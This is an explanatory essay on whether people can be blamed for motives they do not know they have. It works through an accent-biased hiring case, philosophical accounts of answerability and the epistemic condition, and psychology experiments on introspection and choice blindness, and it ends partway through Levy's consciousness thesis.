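# Whether people, and AI systems, can be held responsible for reasons they cannot fully know

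## What it means to be responsible, and what it means not to know one's reasons

A person is morally responsible for an action if others can properly praise or blame them for it. Praise and blame often depend on why the person acted. An accidental injury and one inflicted out of contempt may do the same damage, but people usually resent only the second. The philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped much of the later debate, called resentment, gratitude and similar responses to good or ill will "reactive attitudes", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

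People do not always fully know their own motives, emotions or reasons. This is called self-opacity, and it raises the question of whether people can be responsible for acting on reasons they did not know they had, and if so in what sense.

A manager interviews a job applicant and turns him down. When he asks why, she tells him that he lacks experience, and she means it. But she rejected him because of his accent. If he had given the same answers, with the same work history, in an accent like her own, she would have hired him. She does not know this, and it would upset her to find out.

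The manager is causally responsible for the rejection because she brought it about. Moral responsibility requires more. A small child can cause a disaster without being blameworthy, and so can an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect it to set off an explosion. In the philosopher Gary Watson's terms, the child has an exemption, because nobody can reasonably demand better of a small child. The adult has an excuse, which covers this one act and leaves his general standing as a responsible person unchanged. The manager is an ordinary adult, so she has no exemption and could escape blame only through an excuse.

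### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" may have more than one meaning. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that a full theory of responsibility needs three separate conceptions. Attributability means that an act or attitude shows something about the person. Answerability means that others can fairly ask the person for the reasons they took to support it. Accountability means that others can fairly blame or sanction the person for it, or require them to put things right.

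Two stories about a married couple, George and Martha, illustrate the distinction between answerability and accountability. In the first, Martha hints before each anniversary at the present she would like, but George always misses the hints and brings her carnations, her least favorite flowers, and she is quietly disappointed in him. In the second, she discovers that he has had several affairs and attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker thought that Martha treats George as answerable in the first story and as accountable in the second.

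Whether the manager's decision is attributable to her in the relevant sense depends on how the accent influenced it. If she has come, without noticing, to think of people who speak like the applicant as less capable, the rejection shows something about her, whether or not she would recognise it. Suppose instead that the interview took place over a bad video link, and the unfamiliar accent made his answers so tiring to follow that they seemed weaker than they were. The accent still determined the outcome, but the rejection reveals much less about what she thinks of anyone.

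Answerability is harder. The applicant can ask the manager to explain the rejection, and she has an explanation ready. If he asks about the accent, she can only say that it played no part. As Smith (2012) understood him in her reply, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker held that a demand for reasons makes sense only where the person is aware of the judgment behind the attitude and endorses it. On that view, the manager must answer for the rejection but not for the accent's influence on it. Smith disagreed. She wrote that an employer who sincerely believes in equality may still treat a candidate's race as a reason not to hire, and that it makes perfect sense to call on the employer to answer for it.

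Fairness matters most for accountability, because accountability exposes people to anger and penalties. Someone can think it unfair to discipline the manager for an influence she could not have detected, and still think that the attitude behind it is hers. Her employer could also tell her to see the applicant again without anyone resenting her. A colleague could therefore consistently say that the prejudice is hers, that she owes the applicant a second interview, and that nobody should punish her.

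Smith rejected the three-way split, arguing that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility and that accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. In her view, bare attributability is not responsibility, since obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer does, yet most people do not hold the sufferer responsible for it. Even on her account, how severely others should respond is a separate question.

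### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to be responsible for an act. The control condition concerns the person's power over the act, and the epistemic condition concerns what the person knew or was aware of. *Responsibility Beyond Belief* (Cloos, 2018) gives an example of failing each. I fail the control condition if a gust of wind blows my car door into a passer-by, and the epistemic condition if I spoon cyanide into someone's coffee believing it is sugar.

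Control can be defined without requiring that the person could have done otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 account, the most influential of its type, requires that the process leading to the act be the person's own and that it respond to reasons in an intelligible pattern, though not to every good reason. The manager seems to meet this standard. Nobody forced her, and a sufficiently brilliant work history would presumably have won her over despite the accent. But she could not correct for the accent because she did not know it was influencing her. She had control over the decision but very little over one of the influences on it. This is one case where the control and epistemic conditions overlap, and some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition.

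As for what a person must be aware of, Fernando Rudy-Hiller works through an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To be to blame, John arguably has to be aware of four things:

- what he is doing
- that it is wrong, or at least the features that make it wrong
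- what may come of it
- that he could do something else instead

Philosophers dispute the details of all four, and some deny that awareness is necessary at all.

A person's own motive is not on that list, but it can matter too, because the motive is sometimes what makes an act wrong. Rejecting an applicant is not wrong in itself, for example, but it is wrong to reject him for an accent that has no bearing on the work. The manager knows that she is rejecting the applicant but not that his accent is the reason, so she is unaware of what makes her act wrong. Her ignorance is therefore as much a reason to excuse her as John's is to excuse him, although the fact she missed is about her own mind.

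The awareness required for responsibility is less than knowledge. Gideon Rosen imagined a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man has no good grounds for thinking that he has bought arsenic, so he does not know it, but he is no less guilty. Recent writers therefore tend to equate awareness with true belief and ignorance with the lack of it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*.

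Most writers add that ignorance excuses a person only if they are not to blame for it. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, others may blame him for the broken arm because of that earlier failure. Philosophers call this derivative responsibility. The manager would be in John's position if her company had told her to score the written applications before meeting anyone and she had not bothered.

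The two conditions do not settle every case. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas describe a man, Randy, who promises to pick up bourbon on his way to the office, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. He seems to owe an apology. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* points out that it would be odd to say he controlled his forgetting or knew he was forgetting.

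### Reasons that justify, reasons that move, and mere causes

When the applicant asks "Why did you reject me?", he may want to know what could be said in favour of rejecting him. A consideration that counts in favour of an act is a justifying reason, which philosophers more often call a normative reason. If the job calls for five years of practice and he has two, his inexperience is a justifying reason to turn him down, even if the manager never considered it. So there can be good reasons for a decision even when the person who made it acted on a bad one.

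He may instead want to know what led her to do it. A motivating reason is the consideration that led someone to act, whether or not it justifies the act. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona for her unfaithfulness. She has been faithful, so nothing counts in favor of killing her, but her supposed betrayal moves him to do it. His jealousy also helps to explain the murder, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), it is not his motivating reason in the technical sense, because jealousy is a state he is in and not a consideration he acts on.

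Other explanations of an act refer to causes that were never considerations for anybody, such as fatigue from a bad video link. The man's accent was the manager's motivating reason if she took it as a sign that he was less capable, however quickly and silently she did so, but it was a mere cause if it only wore her out.

Usage of "motivating reason" varies. Logins (2022), in *Stage Setting*, describes someone who picks one of two equally skilled candidates and cites that candidate's skills, when an implicit bias against the other explains the choice. He takes a motivating reason to be what the person sees as the basis of the act, so the skills may be the motivating reason even though they don't explain the choice. By that standard, the manager's motivating reason would be the inexperience she cites. Defining a motivating reason as what in fact led to the act has the advantage of allowing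 for reasons that a person would sincerely deny. It also clarifies that the manager, who knows the applicant has an accent, doesn't know that the accent influenced her decision.

The manager can answer a complaint with a justification or an excuse. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses a poisoned cake to explain J. L. Austin's distinction between the two. A host who serves the cake without knowing about the poison has an excuse, because he did the wrong thing through ignorance. A host who serves it to guests who are about to murder his family may have a justification, meaning he did nothing wrong. A manager who says "He lacked experience" is trying to justify what happened. A manager who says "I had no idea his accent was affecting me" is asking to be excused and concedes that something went wrong.

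### What a person may fail to know

Some things the manager might not know have nothing to do with her own mind. She might misread twelve years of experience on the application as two, which is ignorance of the facts of the act, like John's about the button. Or she might know that she is rejecting the man for his accent and see nothing wrong with it. That is ignorance of wrongness, and philosophers disagree sharply about whether it excuses anyone. Miller, in *The Epistemic Condition*, considers an ancient Greek bookkeeper who manages a slave trader's accounts and, like everyone he knows, believes slavery is permissible. Some philosophers excuse the bookkeeper because he had little chance of learning better. Others reply that his seeing no objection to selling people shows how little he cares about them.

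The first form of self-opacity is being mistaken about one's motive. In the original case, the manager has the facts about the applicant right and would agree that accents should not count, but she is wrong about what motivated her. She may also be wrong about an emotion. Perhaps she felt uneasy during the interview and mistook the feeling for doubt about his competence, or felt it so faintly that she never noticed it. A person can also know that she is uneasy but be wrong about what is making her uneasy.

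The manager may also not know the process that produced her decision. Even if she learned that the accent had influenced her, she would not know how. It might have made his answers sound weaker, or it might have outweighed answers that sounded fine. This last type of ignorance can hardly excuse anyone by itself. Nobody can observe all the workings of their own judgment, so if ignorance of them were enough for an excuse, no decision would be open to blame.

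Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that outside observers do not have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* observes that a person does not normally have to watch her own behaviour to find out that she is happy. Privileged access is knowledge of one's own states that an observer with the same outward evidence could not match. Philosophers dispute how far either extends. They most often treat attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, and conscious experiences, such as sensations, as open to introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), people are often thought to learn about their own unconscious motives and the bases of their decisions much as they learn about other people's. If that is right, the manager is no better placed than a colleague across the table to detect the accent's influence, and a colleague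 who has seen her last fifty hiring decisions may be better placed.

Reasons become harder to know as time passes, because introspection in the strict sense covers only what is in the mind now or was there a moment ago. If the applicant calls a week later, the manager has to remember or reconstruct her reasons. Her explanation about inexperience is a confabulation, which is a false account of why one did something. It differs from a lie because the speaker believes it.

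### Ignorance, error and partial knowledge

"Not fully knowing" one's reasons can mean having no idea of them, having the wrong idea, or knowing only part of the truth. A manager who says of an applicant "I can't tell you why, he just didn't seem right" knows that she can't explain her decision, which gives her a reason to reconsider before she sends the rejection. A manager who wrongly believes she is rejecting him for inexperience has no such prompt. Her error may therefore excuse her more, but it may also do more harm, because the applicant could spend two years gaining experience that would never have got him the job.

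Partial knowledge weakens the excuse of ignorance. Miller also describes a modern bookkeeper who works for a shipping company that is secretly trafficking people. He seems blameless if nothing in his work hints at this, but if he finds some entries suspicious and pushes the thought away, he is plausibly to blame, though perhaps less so than if he had known the truth. A manager who noticed herself wincing at the applicant's accent and chose not to dwell on it is in a similar position.

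A person can also know something without having it in mind. A babysitter who forgets which food the baby is allergic to seems blameworthy even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy at the time. The same might be true of a manager who learned years ago that accents sway her but did not think of it that afternoon. Some philosophers disagree and hold that only what a person is consciously thinking when she acts can satisfy the epistemic condition.

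Finally, the manager's account may be true but incomplete. People often act for more than one reason. Someone may vacuum early in the morning both to save time and to annoy a neighbour, for example. Perhaps the applicant's inexperience and his accent both counted against him. In that case, the manager does not know how much each one counted, and this matters to the applicant. If his inexperience alone would have led her to reject him, the accent did not change the outcome, although her response to it shows as much about her as it would if the accent had been decisive.

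## How well people know their own motives and emotions

The manager who rejected a man for his accent, and sincerely blamed his inexperience, is an invented case, but since the 1970s psychologists have studied how often real people make her mistake. They need to know what influenced someone without relying on that person's account, so they usually change one feature of a situation for some people and not for others, and see whether the two groups respond differently. They then ask people for their reasons.

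### Reasons that did not match the causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described the best-known experiment on the subject in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by, in what was presented as a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, and many looked worried by the question. Nisbett and Wilson had planned to test the effect of scent and found the position effect by accident. They guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items.

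In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them think of the brand Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the share of students who gave the target word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenter suggested that the pairs had affected them, about a third agreed that this was probably true, but these reports did not match the pairs' effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably influenced.

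The third experiment is closer to the manager's case. People watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His accent, looks and mannerisms were essentially the same in both. Most people who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. How much they liked the man overall had affected their view of his accent, which psychologists call a halo effect. The viewers firmly denied this. Those who saw the cold version claimed the opposite, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less.

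People also reported influences that had no effect. In a study of 90 students, some watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. So people can be mistaken when they admit to a bad influence, as well as when they deny one. If the manager confessed that the accent had put her off, her confession would need checking too.

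### Common beliefs about causes

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain a choice usually do not consult any memory of how they made it. Instead, without realising it, they consider what would normally lead someone to make that choice and pick a plausible answer. They might say they liked a pair of stockings because it was sheer, but not because of where it lay on a table. Their beliefs about causes may be explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light, assumptions common in their culture, or generalisations from their own experience. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may simply have worked out why people enjoy parties, and then checked that this reason was plausible because none of his worst enemies had been there.

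If this is right, outsiders should give much the same explanations as the participants in an experiment. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction using a job application. Women read a long file on a candidate for a post at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had a superb academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the candidate was, and said how much each factor had affected each judgement. Other people, who had not seen the file, answered general questions such as how much someone's good looks would affect their liking for her.

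The readers' accounts of what had influenced their judgements of intelligence were almost perfectly accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. For the other three judgements the readers' accounts were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this pattern to common knowledge. Everyone knows that academic success should count towards a judgement of intelligence, but few would guess that expecting to meet someone makes people rate her more kindly.

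Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is correct and also more accurate than the reports of outsiders who know only the general circumstances. This test is demanding, and it is close to the definition of privileged access. The shared mistakes are good evidence that readers and outsiders drew on the same beliefs. The shared successes are weaker evidence, because a reader might have noticed the academic record impressing her while an outsider reached the same answer by general reasoning. John Adair and Barry Spinner similarly argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the comparison with outsiders confounds the test. They also called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and thought that people's guesses about what the experimenters wanted could explain the pair's new data.

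Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits of their experiments themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted poorly which influences would work. An influence can double the frequency of an answer and still not be its main cause, so a student who said they named Tide because it was famous may have given the more important reason. The shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also questioned people afterwards and had not told or trained them to watch their own thinking. The experiments therefore do not show that people could never observe how they reach a decision.

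Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports of their reasons to be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates. For example, someone whom a stranger has just punched knows why she dislikes him. Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people are usually wrong, but they thought even these accurate reports are correct because the person's beliefs about causes happen to fit the case.

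### Choice blindness

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced shoppers as a group. Some shoppers would have picked the pair on the right anyway, so no one can tell whether position decided any particular shopper's choice. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden found a way to show that an individual's stated reason must be false.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. On some rounds the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had picked it. On three of the 15 rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they claimed in a later interview to have spotted raised the figure to no more than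 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Most people who missed a swap went on to explain a choice they had not made. Blind raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the wrong face had. A few cited a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn one. The group repeated the experiment with 80 more people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the wording of the two kinds of explanation by computer in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* and found very few differences. A listener therefore cannot rely on fluency or conviction to tell a true account from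 a confabulated one. This does not show that the explanations of real choices were also confabulated, since a memory and an invention can be expressed in the same words.

People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested the same idea on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard, asking them to mark on a scale how much they agreed with each statement. Half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. When people turned the page over, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed altered versions underneath. The surveillance statement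 was now that it ought to be permitted, so the person's unchanged mark expressed the opposite opinion.

The experimenter asked people to read some statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of the statements had been reversed, and 69% of people accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers and judged that 53% of people had argued unequivocally against their own earlier view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but they still accepted almost a third of reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no more likely than others to notice the reversals.

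#### Mistaken about the choice, or converted?

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, describe two ways to understand what happened to these people. They imagine Helena, who chooses a blue dress over a grey one because it is brighter. The shop assistant puts the grey dress in her bag by mistake. At home Helena finds it, believes she chose it, and tells her flatmate that it is more elegant. She may still prefer the blue dress and wrongly believe that she chose and prefers the grey one, which Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call choice error. Or she may have come to prefer the grey dress because she thinks she chose it, which they call choice change. In that case she is right about what she prefers now, but she does not know that her preference changed, or why.

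They thought that choice change fits at least some of the experiments, especially those on moral and political opinions. It predicts that people who have defended an option they did not choose will tend to choose it if given a second chance, and one of the Lund experiments confirmed this. Older work also shows that people can change their minds without noticing. In a 1973 study that Nisbett and Wilson described, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on bussing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they put the students into like-minded groups of three, each with a fourth student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of those who had favoured bussing ended up against it. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinion, and warned that they would check, the students remembered having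 opposed bussing all along. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered accurately.

Someone who makes a choice error is wrong about what she wants, while someone whose choice has changed knows what she wants but is easier to sway than she thinks. Her reasons for the new choice may be sincere and even good, though they were not her reasons for the first. People can also reject what they wanted. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people who reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action turned it down with very high confidence, and their later preferences shifted as a result. They seem to have identified their choice partly by the movement they had made.

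#### People who notice and say nothing

A third possibility is that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (December 2025), reported two computer-based experiments that measured pupil size, because pupils widen when something surprises people. In one, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and on eight of 30 rounds the computer then displayed the one they had rejected. They mentioned 56% of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. People identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely picked pairs that had not been swapped. Their pupils had widened at the swapped pictures whether or not they said anything.

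Most of those who had mentioned only some of the swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had a fault. Of the ten people who never spoke up, nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for the picture in front of them anyway, so they were playing along rather than confabulating.

The results for faces were less clear. In a test of 23 people with black-and-white portraits like those in the original experiment, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, but their pupils had still widened at the others. They may have noticed those swaps and forgotten them, or some part of the visual system may have registered a mismatch without their ever being aware of it. A 2023 pupil study had favoured an explanation based on mental effort without awareness, but Grassi and colleagues disagreed.

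It is uncertain how far this undermines the older experiments. People in the computer versions reported well over half of the swaps on the spot, against 13% in the card-trick version, so the two situations are not equivalent. It is easier to believe that a computer has made an error than that a photograph has changed on its way across a table. On the other hand, people may find it harder to tell an experimenter to his face that he has made a mistake or is cheating than to complain about a program. Hall and colleagues had argued against the explanation that people in their survey noticed the reversals but stayed silent, because correcting a survey answer is easy and ordinary, and people who had missed the reversals seemed surprised and curious when they learned of them. Choice blindness probably does occur, but published detection rates likely understate how many people noticed something.

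### Reading oneself as one reads others

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended a general theory that would explain why such mistakes are possible. As Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett summarise his view, people learn what is in their own minds largely by interpreting their own behaviour, as another person would, and this interpretation can be mistaken or biased.

In his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*, Carruthers accepted that people have evidence about their own minds that no observer has, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. But he held that they still have to interpret this evidence. The words "I'll hire her" may run through the manager's head when she has decided, or when she is only trying out the idea, and she has to interpret them as one or the other. She does this so quickly that it seems to her like direct knowledge. Carruthers applied the theory to judgements,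 decisions and intentions, but not to sensory experiences, which he thought people can access directly.

Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that people have direct access to many of the contents of their minds but not to the processes that produce them. On their view, the manager can know directly that she doubts the applicant, although she cannot observe how the doubt arose. Carruthers thinks she has to interpret herself even to know that she has the doubt.

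An obvious difficulty for Carruthers's theory is that people know their own intentions even when they are doing nothing. A woman lying awake in the dark can know that she intends to call her sister in the morning. Carruthers can reply that she has imagined the call or said something to herself about it. That is often true, but it is hard to show that such evidence is always present, and critics of the theory see no need to assume that it is.

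### Present feelings

Some of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed suggest that emotions are no easier to know than motives, even though a person can feel them. In 1967 Stuart Valins and Alice Ray had people who were afraid of snakes look at slides while listening to what they believed were their own heartbeats. The sound sped up before electric shocks and stayed steady for pictures of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds without thinking they were heartbeats. But when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no change. Their fear may have lessened without their knowing, or they may have been as frightened as ever and merely become more willing to approach.

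In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) argued more radically that people misjudge even what they are currently feeling, including when they are calm and reflecting carefully. His claim was about the feelings themselves, not their causes. He asked whether joy always feels much the same or is sometimes a thrill and sometimes a sense of expansion, whether it is in the head or the gut, and whether anger is anything more than an experience of bodily arousal. Most people hesitate or disagree over such questions, though they can say at once how many wheels a car has. He reasoned that if people knew their experience better than the outside world, the most basic features of that experience should be at least as obvious to them as the number of wheels on a car.

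He also described his wife remarking that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He considers it honestly, finds no anger and says so, but he is wrong. In his words, "My wife reads my face better than I introspect." He conceded that his wish to think well of himself probably distorts his judgement then, but replied that judgements about emotion are nearly always subject to such distortions.

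Schwitzgebel's questions about joy establish less than he wanted. They ask for a general theory of what emotions are like, and someone without one can still know that she is sad, just as people can recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it. His story about the dishes is better evidence, because in it he gets the emotion itself wrong. But it shows that he misjudged his experience only if his wife was right that he was angry and he felt the anger. His jaw may have been tight and his movements abrupt while he felt nothing in particular, in which case he was wrong about his emotion but right about his experience. Schwitzgebel anticipated this reply and doubted that it could cover every case.

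For anyone interested in motives, it makes little difference whether the man felt his anger and overlooked it or never felt it. Either way, he was angry and sincerely denied it, and his wife could see that he was angry. Neither argument supports the idea that people are very bad at recognising their own strong emotions. People who are terrified, for example, usually know it without being told.

### Evidence that people often do know

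Morris, Carlson and colleagues published some of the best evidence on the other side in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people said how much each feature had influenced their choices.

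To check these answers, the researchers calculated from each person's 100 choices how much weight that person had actually given each feature. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, for example, will usually accept a poor kitchen to get more room. They then compared these weights with the reported ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding people who did so lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

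People were less good at describing how they turned weights into a choice. Some weigh everything in full, and others use shortcuts, such as counting every relevant feature equally or noting which option is better on each feature but not by how much. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Only 40% had weighed everything in full. Earlier researchers often assumed that everybody did, so some of the poor self-knowledge they found may have come from measuring people against the wrong model.

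The other two studies addressed the problem Nisbett and Wilson had raised by comparing the original participants with observers. Each observer saw all the choices one participant had made and tried to work out the weights and method behind them. Although the observers were paid more for more accurate answers and the participants had not been, the observers' average correlations for weights were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were less likely to identify the full method. So people had an advantage over well-informed outsiders, which Nisbett and Wilson had not found in the job application study.

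The results for weights surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 people, mostly academics and graduate students who work on decision-making, and asked them to predict the outcome. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44 for weights, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Their average prediction for method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

People could have done better than observers without seeing their own reasoning directly. They might have remembered earlier house-hunting, or known that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the result, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate. Carruthers could also accept the result, since a participant who muttered "too much traffic" to herself would have had evidence that her observer lacked. Either way, participants knew something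 about their reasons that observers could not have learned from the choices.

The studies differed from ordinary life in ways that probably helped people recognize what influenced their choices. The features were laid out in a table, the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the choices concerned homes and films. Morris and colleagues warned that when people choose between other people, they may prefer not to know, or not to say, what sways them. The shoppers found the position of the stockings an absurd or shameful influence on their choice, but people would not see any of the nine features that way.

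That difference affects what the stocking experiment can prove. *Telling Just What We Know*, a reassessment of the experiment published in the journal *Philosophy* in December 2025, argues that sceptics make two mistakes. They assume that introspection should target the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself. They also treat the shoppers' answers as introspection, when the shoppers may have been reasoning about their choice or trying to remember it.

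Suppose that a shopper handled all four pairs, and the last one seemed softer to her. If she says she chose it for its softness, she may be reporting her deliberation correctly. Its position helped make it seem softer, but she could not have discovered that by attending to her own thoughts. In the previous section's terms, softness was the consideration she acted on and position was a mere cause. Her introspection may therefore have been accurate, but it doesn't fully explain why she preferred that pair to three others exactly like it. Someone who has lost out on a job often wants an answer to that kind of question.

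### What people know well and what they know badly

People are good at knowing what is currently in their minds, at least when it is plain. Nisbett and Wilson granted that a person knows what she is attending to, what sensations she has and what she is trying to do, along with many facts about her past. They thought she also knows more than an observer about her emotions, opinions and plans. Even Schwitzgebel accepted that someone looking at a bright red object in good light could hardly be wrong about experiencing red. Such knowledge often helps to explain an action. For example, a man accused of ignoring a friend in the street may know that he did not see her.

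People are also fairly good at reporting which considerations they weighed deliberately and recently. The evidence from homes and films supports this, as does research on professionals. Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could describe, at least roughly, how much they relied on different pieces of information. They suspected that the professionals were only repeating rules they had learned. But someone who states the rule she follows gives a true account of her reasons, however she came to know the rule.

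People's knowledge of their emotions and general attitudes is more mixed. They usually notice strong feelings, but can miss mild irritation or unease that others see in them. They usually know what they currently think about a subject they care about, but are much worse at knowing whether they thought the same a week earlier.

People are worst at detecting influences that do not seem like reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the effects of the order in which they saw things, the setting, and the absence of something, such as a smile. They expected the same of posture, gaze and tone of voice, which affect how people judge one another but are hard to put into words. They also expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as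 insightful about their own minds were no more accurate than others.

So the manager can probably say whether she looked at the applicant's work history and whether she cared about it. If she had scored fifty candidates from a table, she could probably say roughly how much weight she gave it. She is much less able to tell whether the applicant's voice made his work history seem weaker than it was.

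## The argument that people are not to blame for motives hidden from them

The manager had little chance of noticing that the applicant's voice was affecting her judgement, so it may seem unfair to blame her for it. Anyone who sincerely misunderstands their own motives could claim the same excuse. The argument behind it runs:

1. A person is to blame for an act only if she was aware of what made it wrong.
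2. Sometimes the motive is what makes an act wrong.
3. People are often unaware of their motives.
4. So people are often not to blame for acts that are wrong because of their motives.

A shorter version of the argument drops the second premise and concludes that people are often not to blame for what they do, which does not follow. Suppose a teacher gives a student's essay a lower mark than she knows it deserves. She thinks she is teaching him humility, but her real motive is envy of his talent. She does not know she is envious, which might excuse the envy, but she is still to blame for the mark because she knows it is unfair.

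Psychological evidence supports the claim that people are often unaware of their motives, but it is much stronger for influences that do not seem like reasons than for considerations people weigh deliberately. Philosophers disagree most about whether blame requires awareness. People often accept ignorance as an excuse, as when someone bumps into a stranger and says "I didn't see you there." But King and Carruthers (2022) point out in *Responsibility and Consciousness* that people do not always accept it. People sometimes feel guilty on discovering that an old motive was less noble than they thought, and they blame others for motives that everyone except the person concerned can see. An unguarded remark can even seem worse than a considered one, because it seems to reveal more about the speaker.

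However, guilt of this kind is weak evidence of blame. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagined an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. Everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal. When he later sees that it was unfair, he should apologise, and making excuses would be unseemly. Rosen still thought that the father was not to blame, and that he should feel what Bernard Williams called agent regret, like a driver who injures a pedestrian through no fault of his own. If that is right, someone can feel terrible about a motive without being to blame for it. Ordinary reactions therefore do not settle whether blame requires awareness, and anyone who thinks blame requires awareness has to explain why.

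### Levy's consciousness thesis

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Levy argued that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015) explains that these are the facts, as the person believes them to be, that make the act good or bad. A would-be poisoner who mistakes sugar for cyanide is therefore conscious of the right kind of fact. Levy did not require people to be conscious of every mental state that shapes their behaviour, because then nobody would be responsible for anything.

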